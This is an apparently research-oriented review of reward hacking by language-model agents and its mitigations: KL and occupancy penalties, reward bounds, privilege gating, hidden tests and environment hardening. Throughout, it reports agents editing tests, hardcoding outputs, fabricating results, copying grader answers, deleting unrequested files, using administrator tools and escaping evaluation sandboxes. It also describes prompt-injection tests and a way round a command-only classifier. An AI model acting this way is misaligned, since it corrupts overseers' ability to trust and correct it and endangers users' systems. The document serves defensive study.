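$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. A policy's discounted reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is simply the average reward under this distribution.

A short argument connects occupancy to the true reward. Rescale the true reward $z$ and the proxy $\hat z$ so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. Then $\hat z=\rho z+e$, where the error $e$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference. The inequality behind Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty, applied to states and actions instead of single responses, limits how large the average of $e$ can be under another policy. Rearranging gives

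$$E_\pi[z]\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(E_\pi[\hat z]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the trained policy, minus 1.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by two standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward has risen by at least one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the bound falls to $-0.5$, so the true reward may have fallen. Developers need to know $\rho$ to use the bound, so they have to measure the true reward on some of the reference policy's behaviour. They don't have to measure it on the trained policy's behaviour, which would be harder. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any policy will achieve a positive bound.

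Nobody can compute the occupancy measure of a large policy exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates how much more common each state and action is under the policy than under the reference, and the algorithm lowers the reward accordingly. The algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

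They tested the method in five settings. The table covers four of them and shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.33 | -1.15 | -0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | -12.26 | -29.57 | -12.20 | -11.17 | -2.65 |
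| Glucose | -72.6 | -599.0 | -73.4 | -47.6 | -43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The action-based KL penalty prevented the collapse in every case, but in the glucose and pandemic simulations the policy performed only about as well as it had at the start. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the possible improvement on glucose but only 11% on the pandemic. In the traffic simulation, the action-based KL penalty already achieved most of the improvement.

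In the glucose simulation, penalizing occupancy seems to matter more than choosing chi-squared over KL, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached -48.9. Chi-squared made more difference in the tomato environment, where the KL penalty on occupancy reached only 6.86. Including actions in the occupancy measure can also matter. In the traffic simulation, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored -2.18, worse than the ordinary KL penalty.

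The fifth setting was a chatbot, where each response is a single step, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. All the figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and developers normally couldn't identify that strength.

None of the multi-step settings involved a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy and action penalties to diverge once developers trained language-model agents with tools, but they didn't test this. A discriminator for a coding agent would have to judge how unusual an entire file system is, which seems much harder than judging a glucose level.

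A more basic problem is that no penalty strength may work when the exploit raises the proxy reward much more than honest improvement does. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one trained on the true reward and one that hacked the proxy. For each of ten training runs, it checked whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward first, and often none would. For example, suppose honest improvement adds 1 to the proxy reward at a divergence of 1, and the hack adds 5 at a divergence of 2. A penalty coefficient above 1 ranks the improved policy below the starting policy, but the coefficient has to exceed 4 to rank the hack below the improved policy. The test covered only these three policies, so training with the penalty could still find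 a different policy that improves on the starting one.

### Rewards for outcomes

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not distinguish a trivial loss from a disaster if both are worse than the reference. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale that does, based on two values. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a trajectory unrelated to human preferences, such as one that leaves the environment in a random arrangement. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline. An agent that undoes most of what people have built falls most of the way to the orthogonal value, which they call catastrophic. A malicious agent could do even worse, but they are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product of pursuing something else.

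The same team's paper on outcome-based rewards gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The developers could correct the reward once they noticed either trick, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

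Marklund and colleagues make this precise by asking how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. In their model, an outcome is a whole sequence of future observations, and the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

In a simplified version, every outcome has one of $L$ labels, and only outcomes with one randomly chosen label turn out to be possible. The agent picks the possible outcome with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer can't predict the label, the top-scoring outcome has to be safe under nearly all of them. If a random outcome is safe with probability $q$ and the designer wants a safe result with probability $v$, each label requires at least $\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,q)$ of information, where the KL divergence compares two biased coins. With $p=1/L$, the total is

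$$I(r;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,q)$$

The general theorem has the same form, with $p$ as the greatest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. If $v$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A comparison between two trajectories supplies at most one bit, so annotators would need to make at least 4 billion comparisons. If $p$ were one in a million, 4 million comparisons would satisfy the bound.

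The conclusion therefore depends heavily on $p$, which nobody has measured for a real agent. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes with the same value, so that $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that $p$ stays tiny if similar outcomes are possible in the same circumstances. But if a broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely" is nearly always within reach, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound becomes small. A reward model built on a pretrained language model also starts with a lot of information about what people want, which counts towards the total.

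They also prove a more hopeful result about limited optimisation. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy combined with some strength of KL penalty does better than behaviour chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. The theorem doesn't identify the right strength. It also uses an uninformed reference policy, which contains no information about how to edit a simulator, while a language model used as the reference may contain exactly that information.

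### Which agents train with a KL penalty?

Agent-training reports from 2026 differ on whether to penalise divergence from a fixed reference policy. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes software engineering agents, removes the penalty so that the policy can optimise "more aggressively" towards a verifiable reward. The training objective printed in *MiMo-V2.6* also has no such penalty.

Other papers keep the KL penalty. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) includes a KL term towards a reference policy when training agents for software and command-line tasks, and *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) includes one in its objective for tool use. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared training with and without the penalty and found no noticeable effect on success rates for the training tasks. This result doesn't show whether the agents exploited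 the reward.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a KL penalty prevented GRPO from collapsing when the only reward came at the end. These models were trained from scratch and had no earlier model to stay close to, so the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the training data. Like a trust region, such a penalty limits how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it drifts over many updates.

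*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) controls this short-term drift without relying on a penalty. Its agents generate trajectories while training continues, so some of the data come from an outdated policy. The method discards trajectories that are too old and mixes several kinds of task in every batch. When the researchers alternated between tasks instead, tool calls began to fail and the reward collapsed.

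These reports are too few to establish what is usual, and none describes the training of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models. They do show that "uses a KL penalty" can mean quite different things. Even a penalty towards a fixed reference may be too weak to matter. *Target Policy Optimization* used a coefficient of 0.001 for a language model solving school mathematics problems, a twentieth of the strongest penalty in UK AISI's main experiments, where the models still usually learned to exploit the tests.

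Long trajectories make the coefficient $\beta$ harder to choose. If an agent writes 130,000 tokens, the harmless shift between two wordings adds up to 104 nats. $\beta$ then has to be below about 0.01 to keep the penalty on that shift below a reward of 1. With $\beta$ that low, the penalty for raising the probability of the harmful action to 50% is less than 0.04. Developers who want an agent to change its style at all may have to accept a penalty that barely discourages a single decisive action.

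*SWE-Master*'s reason for dropping the penalty is sound if the verifiable reward is correct. A test suite doesn't make the random errors that a learned reward model does, but it can be wrong about anything it doesn't check.

### When tests or a model judge supply the reward

Suppose a test suite runs a program on 20 inputs, and the agent writes code that recognises those inputs and prints the expected answers. The program will pass every time, so an ensemble of five runs of the suite shows no disagreement, and a conservative objective that penalises disagreement subtracts nothing. The uncertainty is about how the program behaves on inputs the suite leaves out.

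Several language models can judge the result instead, but they have the same difficulty if they all see only the final program and the test results. Even a well-calibrated judge can't penalize the agent for editing the simulator if it never sees the edit. The missing information causes shared errors in addition to those that the judges have in common from their training.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks formal proof checkers first among ways to check an agent's work, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with a model's opinion last. It cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. The ranking is useful when the claim being checked is fixed, but even a proof checker confirms only the theorem as written, and an agent that helps write the theorem can choose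 an easier one to prove.

Developers sometimes combine tests with a judge to get more information about each trajectory. When every solution to a problem passes, tests alone give no reason to prefer one to another. *MiMo-V2.6* uses a grading agent to compare such solutions, and this grading took 12.7% of the larger model's computation for reinforcement learning. A judge can catch poor work that the tests miss, but it also gives the policy another score to exploit.

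Wang and colleagues divide a trajectory into stages, such as diagnosing and repairing a fault, and reward each stage that meets its goal. Code checks some of the goals, and a language model judges the rest. They note that if a goal requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the program, an agent can run the same test command several times to convince the judge that it met the goal.

The defence has two parts. First, programs penalise the agent for repeated commands and commands that do nothing, but never give it a positive reward. Second, the stage rewards are small. A successful trajectory earns 1, plus or minus 0.5 for a stage, and a failed one earns -1, plus or minus 0.2. A high rating from the judge therefore can't make a failed trajectory score higher than a successful one, unless the successful one contains a penalised command.

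The small scale gives less protection than it seems to when every attempt at a problem fails. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for each stage and divides by the standard deviation. If all the attempts earned -1 for the outcome, the only differences come from the judged stages and the command checks, and the division enlarges them to the usual size. A gap of 0.4 between a stage the judge scored well and one it didn't can then count as much as the gap between success and failure on other problems. The judge also has the most influence on these problems, because Wang and colleagues use the stage rewards only when no attempts succeed or at least 75% do.

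### Uncertainty over steps and whole trajectories

A single score at the end of a trajectory does not show which actions earned it. The simplest solution is to give every step the same credit. *InftyThink+* (2026) does this for long mathematical reasoning because rewards for individual steps are "often noisy and difficult to define". *AttnSR* (2026) divides the credit by working backwards from the last step, using the model's attention (how strongly it drew on each earlier step).

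Better credit assignment helps an agent learn, but it doesn't correct the final score. If an agent passed the tests by editing them, the edit produced the reward. An accurate method would give the edit most of the credit, so the agent might learn the exploit faster.

Scoring steps with a learned model brings back the familiar kind of reward uncertainty, along with a new source of error. A *process reward model* typically predicts the chance of eventual success from a partial solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits its error in two:

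$$\hat r(c)-q_2(c)=\big[\hat r(c)-q_1(c)\big]+\big[q_1(c)-q_2(c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the partial solution, $q_1$ is the true chance of success if the policy that supplied the training data continues from there, and $q_2$ is the chance if the current policy continues. The first bracket is the model's own error, and the second appears even if the model is perfect. For example, if the old policy would succeed 80% of the time and the current one 50%, a perfect model's score is 0.3 too high. Step rewards go out of date as training changes the policy. The paper found larger overestimates on problems unlike the training data, but it studied mathematical reasoning, not tool use.

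Work on uncertainty in agents grew in 2026, though most of it estimates whether the agent will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an uncertainty estimate should cover the whole trajectory and predict its reward. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three summaries of an agent's confidence: the last value, the average and the lowest. The choice matters because one failed step can make the whole task fail. If an agent is 99% confident in each of 49 steps and 30% confident in another, its average confidence is 98%, but its chance of success is only about 18% if the steps fail independently and any failure is fatal.

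An agent that has found a reliable exploit should be very confident, correctly, that it will get a high reward, so its confidence doesn't help identify errors in the reward. *SELAUR* (2026) adds the policy's uncertainty about its own tokens to the reward for steps in failed trajectories, to encourage exploration. This may be a good way to learn from failure, but a conservative objective would penalize uncertainty rather than reward it.

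The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the problem that conservative objectives address, but very little published work estimates how likely the reward for an agent's whole trajectory is to be wrong. None of the methods that do so lowers the reward to account for the possibility that the tests missed something.

A useful estimate would need checks that can fail in different ways. For example, two teams could write separate test suites from the same specification. Code that recognises the inputs in one suite would probably fail the other, and the gap between the two scores would reveal an error that rerunning either suite would miss. This works only while the agent can't read or change the second suite.

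## How does limiting an agent's permissions limit reward exploitation?

An agent's *privileges*, or permissions, are what it can read, change, run or contact. Keeping a second test suite out of its reach means restricting these privileges. Privilege gating enforces such limits from outside the policy, for example in the operating system, the network or the program that carries out tool calls, so the policy can't take a blocked action however high its learned reward.

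### A bound that ignores the learned reward

Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions that the gate allows in state $s$. The lowest total of true reward that any policy can end up with from $s$ onwards satisfies

$$m_A(s)=\min_{a\in A(s)}\left\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,E[m_A(s')]\right\}$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. The highest total, $M_A(s)$, satisfies the same equation with a maximum instead of a minimum. Every policy behind the gate falls between these values, so even the most misleading learned reward costs at most $M_A-m_A$ compared with the best allowed policy. Removing actions never lowers $m_A$ and never raises $M_A$. A well-chosen gate raises $m_A$ a lot and leaves $M_A$ almost unchanged.

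In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but C's learned reward was 6. Blocking C raises the worst possible true reward from 0 to 1 and leaves the best at 2. The KL-penalised optimum keeps the same form, except that C's probability is set to zero and the probabilities of A and B are rescaled to sum to 1. At $\beta=0.5$, blocking C raises the mean true reward from 0.02 to 1.76. If C's true reward had also been 6, blocking it would have lowered the best possible true reward from 6 to 2.

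A penalty only discourages an exploit, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, as probably happened in UK AISI's coding experiments. A gate sets the exploit's probability to zero. It also makes the penalty easier to set, because developers who need a very small $\beta$ for a long-running agent don't have to rely on the penalty to stop the agent from deleting a database.

The bound does not cover errors among the allowed actions. If the reward model had scored A at 3 instead of 1, blocking C would not stop the policy from choosing A over B, the better action. The same problem arises in Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent for an energy grid. Read-only access to the simulator would stop the agent from editing it to pass the tests. But adjusting the safety thresholds is part of the agent's job, so it could still loosen them to reduce the number of recorded power cuts.

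Developers also have to consider what the allowed actions can do together. Reading customer records and sending email may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both can leak the records. An agent with a general programming tool can also do whatever the programs it writes can do. The equation for $m_A$ covers all such sequences of actions, but it assumes that the restrictions are enforced correctly, and nobody can compute it for a large software environment.

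### Ways to block an action

An agent can't read or change a resource that is hidden from it, so hiding a file of expected answers prevents the agent from copying them. Read-only access prevents changes, but the agent can still tailor its work to what it reads. Network limits stop it from downloading a published solution or contacting outside systems, but they also block access to documentation and software it may need for honest work.

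Some actions are sometimes necessary but can't be undone, such as making a payment or deleting records. Developers can require a person's approval for these. The protection depends on how often the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request and how often the agent can ask. If the error rate is $q$ and mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ harmful requests gets through is

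$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1%, this probability is 1% for a single request and 63% for a hundred. The error rate may also rise during training, because if the action earns a high reward, training reinforces whatever wording gets it approved. Limiting the number of requests lowers the probability for a given error rate, but it doesn't stop the requests from becoming more persuasive.

### Showing only the tools a task needs

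*Least privilege* is the security principle that a process should get only the access its current task needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies it to the list of tools an agent can see. Its method, risk-aware causal gating, recomputes the list at every step.

Each tool comes with a description of the facts it requires, the facts it establishes, its cost and its risk level. Riskier tools also require authorisation facts, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. The method searches for the best sequence of tools from the current state to the goal and finds the tools that could come next, $F_t$. The agent sees

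$$V_t=\{i\in F_t:\ \rho_i=\text{low}\ \text{ or }\ \alpha_i\subseteq s_t\}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the risk of tool $i$, $\alpha_i$ its authorisation facts and $s_t$ the facts established so far. An agent replying to an email gets the sending tool only once the recipient is confirmed. An agent summarising the same email never gets it. If no trusted step can supply a missing authorisation, the method withholds the risky tool and asks for human intervention.

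The method also uses a penalty to choose between sequences. A sequence's score is its total cost plus $\lambda$ times its total risk, where a medium-risk tool counts 1 and a high-risk tool 4. With Iyer and Babu's default of $\lambda=2$ and a cost of 1 per tool, the search will take up to eight extra steps to avoid one high-risk action. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 never exposed an unauthorised tool, because the gate doesn't depend on the score. But the search kept choosing risky shortcuts that the gate blocked, and half the tasks that needed authorisation failed.

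The method was tested against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The test used 240 attacks on 80 tasks for each of seven language models. With the same search but no risk gate, every model called the targeted high-risk tool in 25% of trials. With the gate, no model called it, and the models still completed every task that required authorisation. Token use rose by about 17%.

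The figure is 25% for every model because a quarter of the benchmark's tasks offered a risky shortcut. The zero is also expected, since a model can't call a tool it doesn't have. The more informative result is that the models could still finish their work, but Iyer and Babu wrote both the tasks and the tool descriptions, and real tools are harder to describe so neatly.

None of these attacks involved a learned reward, but the guarantee holds whatever the agent's reason for calling the tool. It does require that the authorisation come from a source the agent's inputs and actions can't alter. When injected text could set the authorisation facts, a simulated agent that obeyed every visible injection was back at 25%. Reinforcement learning makes this weakness more serious. A policy produces many thousands of trajectories during training, and if an allowed action can mark a recipient as confirmed,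 training will reinforce that action whenever sending the email earns reward.

### Halting in unknown territory

A gate can also respond to uncertainty. MOReL, an offline reinforcement learning method that Kidambi and others proposed in 2020, learns several models of the environment from recorded behaviour and trains the policy in the simulated world they predict. If the models disagree too much about what an action would do, the simulation moves to a halt state, which gives a low reward and has no way out:

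$$s'=\begin{cases}\text{halt} & \text{if }\max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\|>\tau\\[2pt] \hat f(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, $\hat f$ the prediction that the simulation uses and $\tau$ the largest disagreement allowed.

A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose that the predictions are exact wherever the models agree, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the halt state gives 0 forever. Until the policy leaves familiar territory at step $T$, its simulated and real rewards are the same. After that, the simulation gives the lowest possible reward. The simulated total therefore never exceeds the real one, and it falls short by at most

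$$\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. The simulation can understate a policy's total by up to about 90 if the policy leaves familiar territory after 10 steps, but by less than 1 if it leaves after 500. The simulated total is thus a lower bound, like those that conservative objectives use, and Dai and colleagues' rule for unsupported tokens has the same structure.

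MOReL guards against errors in predicting the environment, but not against errors in the reward. Developers could end a trajectory when an ensemble of reward models disagrees, but this would miss any mistake that all the models share. They would also have to penalize halting enough that the policy doesn't learn to trigger it deliberately. If every ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and halting gives 0, a policy facing a long task will learn to halt immediately.

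Outside a simulation, stopping can itself cause damage. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and new copies unusable. A halt state in a real system therefore needs either a safe way to undo the work or someone to take over, as in the methods where the agent asks a mentor for help.

### Hidden and read-only tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often coding agents exploit tests that they can read and edit. They altered tests from existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task. One version had a single wrong expected value, and another had two tests that required incompatible results. They told the agents to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions.

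On 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when the tests contained one wrong value and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On 103 self-contained programming problems whose tests contained one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. The agents edited tests, wrote code that recognised particular tests, changed how values were compared for equality, or kept a hidden record so that the same input could give different results.

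Zhong and colleagues then compared full access to the tests with read-only and hidden tests on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests. It helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly in this way. On the tasks with incompatible tests, editing accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, most of which need only permission to read the tests and write the program.

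The read-only condition restored the original tests before scoring, so editing them could not increase the agent's reward. Restoring the tests is often easier than controlling every write to a file, but it wouldn't be enough where the edit itself does harm.

The drawback of hiding tests is that they also provide information about the task. An honest programmer uses a failing test to find a bug. In the bound, hiding the tests raises $m_A$ and lowers $M_A$, and read-only access is a compromise between these two effects.

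More detailed instructions, which told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, also cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the self-contained problems with incompatible tests. Similar instructions cut it only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. Letting GPT-5 abandon a task and flag it for a person lowered the SWE-bench rate further, to 9%, but this option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. These measures depend on the model's cooperation, and a policy trained to maximise its test score might learn to ignore them.

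### Hardening a whole environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied tasks that, unlike impossible tasks, have both an honest solution and a shortcut. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek processed data, investigated logs, sped up programs and reconstructed damaged datasets. A grader outside the agent's environment checked the results, and a separate rule-based check searched the activity logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

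The baseline environment had grading scripts and related files in the agent's workspace, as is common practice. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then tried four protective measures, separately and together.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
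| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and strict output format | 3.8% |
| All four measures | 0.8% |

Average task success was 83.2% in the baseline environment and 82.8% with all four measures, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is good evidence that developers can prevent many exploits with little loss of task success. But the evidence is for the four measures combined, and access limits alone removed a little over a third of the exploits. If each measure had removed its share independently, all four would have left 1.3%. The actual figure was 0.8%, which suggests that the measures block somewhat different exploits.

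Two of Thaman's cases show why both kinds of measure are necessary. In one, an agent running on o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the grader used, and copied them instead of analysing a large log. When it couldn't access that file, the agent solved the task honestly. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small model but made up plausible evaluation results, after reading that only their format would be checked on submission. The agent had to be able to write a results file, so no sensible file permission would have prevented this, but recomputing the results exposed it.

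The comparison with hidden tests explains why hardening had so little downside here. Honest work doesn't require the grader's answer file, so removing the file doesn't change $M_A$. Developers should probably start by restricting resources like this, which help only an agent that cheats.

A low exploit rate is a weak reason to leave such resources available. Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the opportunities for cheating unchanged. No model's exploit rate fell, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks reached 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small aren't statistically significant on their own. Zhong and colleagues instead found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Both results can be right, because difficulty makes cheating relatively more attractive when an honest solution exists, but may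 only make the code harder to understand well enough to cheat when none does.

Both studies tested finished models rather than training a policy with a permission gate in place. They therefore measure what models already tend to try, not what a policy would learn to try over a long training run.

### What developers restrict during training

Blocking an exploit during training keeps it from earning a reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. Two 2026 reports on agent models describe this.

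The most common exploit that *MiMo-V2.6* describes in software repair was retrieving a bug's published fix instead of working it out. The developers removed later versions from the project's history and deleted logs, caches and compiled files that could reveal the fix. They also cut the environment off from the network but kept the outside software each project needs to run. For general office tasks, they replaced online services with local copies that they could reset after each attempt.

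Before training on any environment, the developers had a separate "hack agent" search it for remaining leaks. The agent found many exploits that earlier training and the existing clean-up had not revealed, and repeated rounds of fixes exposed more. The developers continued until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it shows only that one agent failed to find an exploit. The policy could still find one as it becomes more capable during training.

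Some exploits still got through. Audits of trajectories continued during training, and a grading agent set the reward to zero when it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked or outside answer. The confirmed rate stayed below 2%, which would be about 500 of the roughly 25,000 trajectories in each training step, but this excludes any exploits the grader missed. Unlike a gate, a zero reward trains the policy against exploits that the grader catches, though it may also favour those that the grader doesn't recognise.

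*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model for command-line work, describes similar clean-up and auditing but gives no exploit rates. Its system also checks tool calls while the agent is working. If a call would retrieve an existing solution or hidden test material, the system blocks it and notifies the agent, which can then continue the task. This keeps a mostly honest attempt usable as training data, though a policy can also learn from the notifications which calls are blocked.

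The developers wrote the blocking rules from exploits they had observed. These rules leave every unlisted action available, so a new exploit works until somebody notices it. For tasks that involve rebuilding a program, *IQuest-Q1* instead uses a fresh environment containing only the compiled program and its documentation. Starting from nothing and adding only what the task needs is closer to least privilege, and it doesn't require the developers to predict each exploit. This is harder for open-ended work, where nobody knows in advance which files the agent will need.

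Developers sometimes widen access too. In its security tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* gives agents a runnable copy of the program they are examining, which a comparable benchmark withholds. Human researchers normally run and inspect such programs, so withholding them would make honest work harder. The developers instead made the check stricter by requiring an agent to trigger the specified type of fault at the specified place, because large programs can crash in many unrelated ways.

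In a group of agents, one agent may set the permissions of the others. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to run organisations of up to nine agents across 147 environments. A lead agent hires specialists and decides which tools each one gets. All the agents share the same policy, so this division of tools is part of the policy's own behaviour and doesn't constrain it from outside. The cap on the number of specialists is a gate in the sense used here, because the surrounding system blocks attempts to exceed it. The agents also share files and messages, so a specialist without a tool could ask another agent to use it.

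Zarov and colleagues group the reward hacks in their environments by type. Some types depend on what the agent can access, such as leaked reference answers and solutions recoverable from the environment. Others, such as lookup tables and constant answers, require only permission to submit work.

### From tests to learned rewards

Most of these rewards come from programs that check the work. About two-thirds of the tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* were coding, and both benchmarks check results automatically. An agent that exploits such a check often relies on a particular resource, such as a test file or a stored answer, which developers can protect.

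Errors in a learned reward more often concern ordinary outputs. An assistant needs no special permission to write a longer answer or turn it into a list, and Cohen and colleagues' trained teacher exploited its reward by saying nothing. Design tasks made up 13% of the training mix in *MiMo-V2.6*, and a model judged the more open-ended ones by comparing the finished designs. Cutting the agent's network connection would not prevent the judge from overrating a web page.

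Access limits still help protect the systems around a learned reward. An agent that can edit the reward model, its instructions or the recorded scores can raise its reward without finding a response that the model overrates. Developers can keep these outside the agent's environment, as they do with a test suite. Restricting permissions also prevents harmful actions, such as deleting a customer database, whether the reward comes from a test or a learned model.

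Developers can also restrict the form of what the judge receives. If a program had passed only a plain number to the judge as the final answer, the policies in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment could not have raised their scores with strange formatting. This has little downside for mathematics, but an essay has no such format, and any filter that lets a good essay through will also let through a bad one written to please the judge.

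## Do agents keep within the permissions a task needs?

A permission that an agent needs for one purpose usually allows other actions too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder containing two rubbish files, two project files and a backup of login credentials. Tidying requires permission to delete files, but the request justified deleting only the rubbish. Three of the four coding agents also deleted the backup.

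A gate could have protected the backup only if someone had worked out beforehand that the task didn't involve it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. Commenting on an issue in a software project requires write access to one comment box, while summarising the issue requires only read access. Something has to infer these limits from the request, which often doesn't mention them.

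Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. If using more access than a task needs earns the reward more reliably, training reinforces it unless the reward function penalises the extra access.

### What approvals and isolation miss

One safeguard is to ask the user to approve each risky action. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who approve nearly all prompts may also stop reading them.

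Anthropic then built an automatic mode in which a classifier makes these decisions. The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of a selected set of 52 overeager actions. With so few actions, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

An outside test that Tu and Tu cite found that the classifier's miss rate was as high as 81% and that 36.8% of the actions fell outside its scope. An agent can often achieve the same result by editing a file as by running a command, so it can often bypass a check that covers only commands.

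Isolation can also fail. OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under evaluation had left the environment meant to contain them in July. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose lower-privilege tools when these are enough. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each offering six tools, any one of which could complete the task. Three are standard tools, and the other three have unnecessary power, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval step. Two language models and then two human reviewers checked that the standard tools were sufficient, so an agent that picks a more powerful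 one can't have needed it.

In one scenario, an agent running on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The standard enrolment tool returned a temporary "service unavailable" error. The agent could have retried it or used either of the other standard tools, but it used an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through, bypassing the usual constraints.

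By design, every standard tool fails the first time an agent calls it and works the second time, while the powerful tools always work. An agent has up to five turns, and its behaviour counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

Across eleven models, the rate of over-privileged behaviour ranged from about 2.6% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and six models exceeded 30%. Temporary failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in another 13 after trying one standard tool and another 35 after trying two. Its overall rate was 9.7%, while counting only its first choices would have given 0.9%.

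General safety training didn't reliably lower the over-privileged rate. Yang and colleagues tried AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests, but this evidently doesn't teach a model which tool to use for a harmless request. AgentAlign cut the harmful-behaviour score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, the over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

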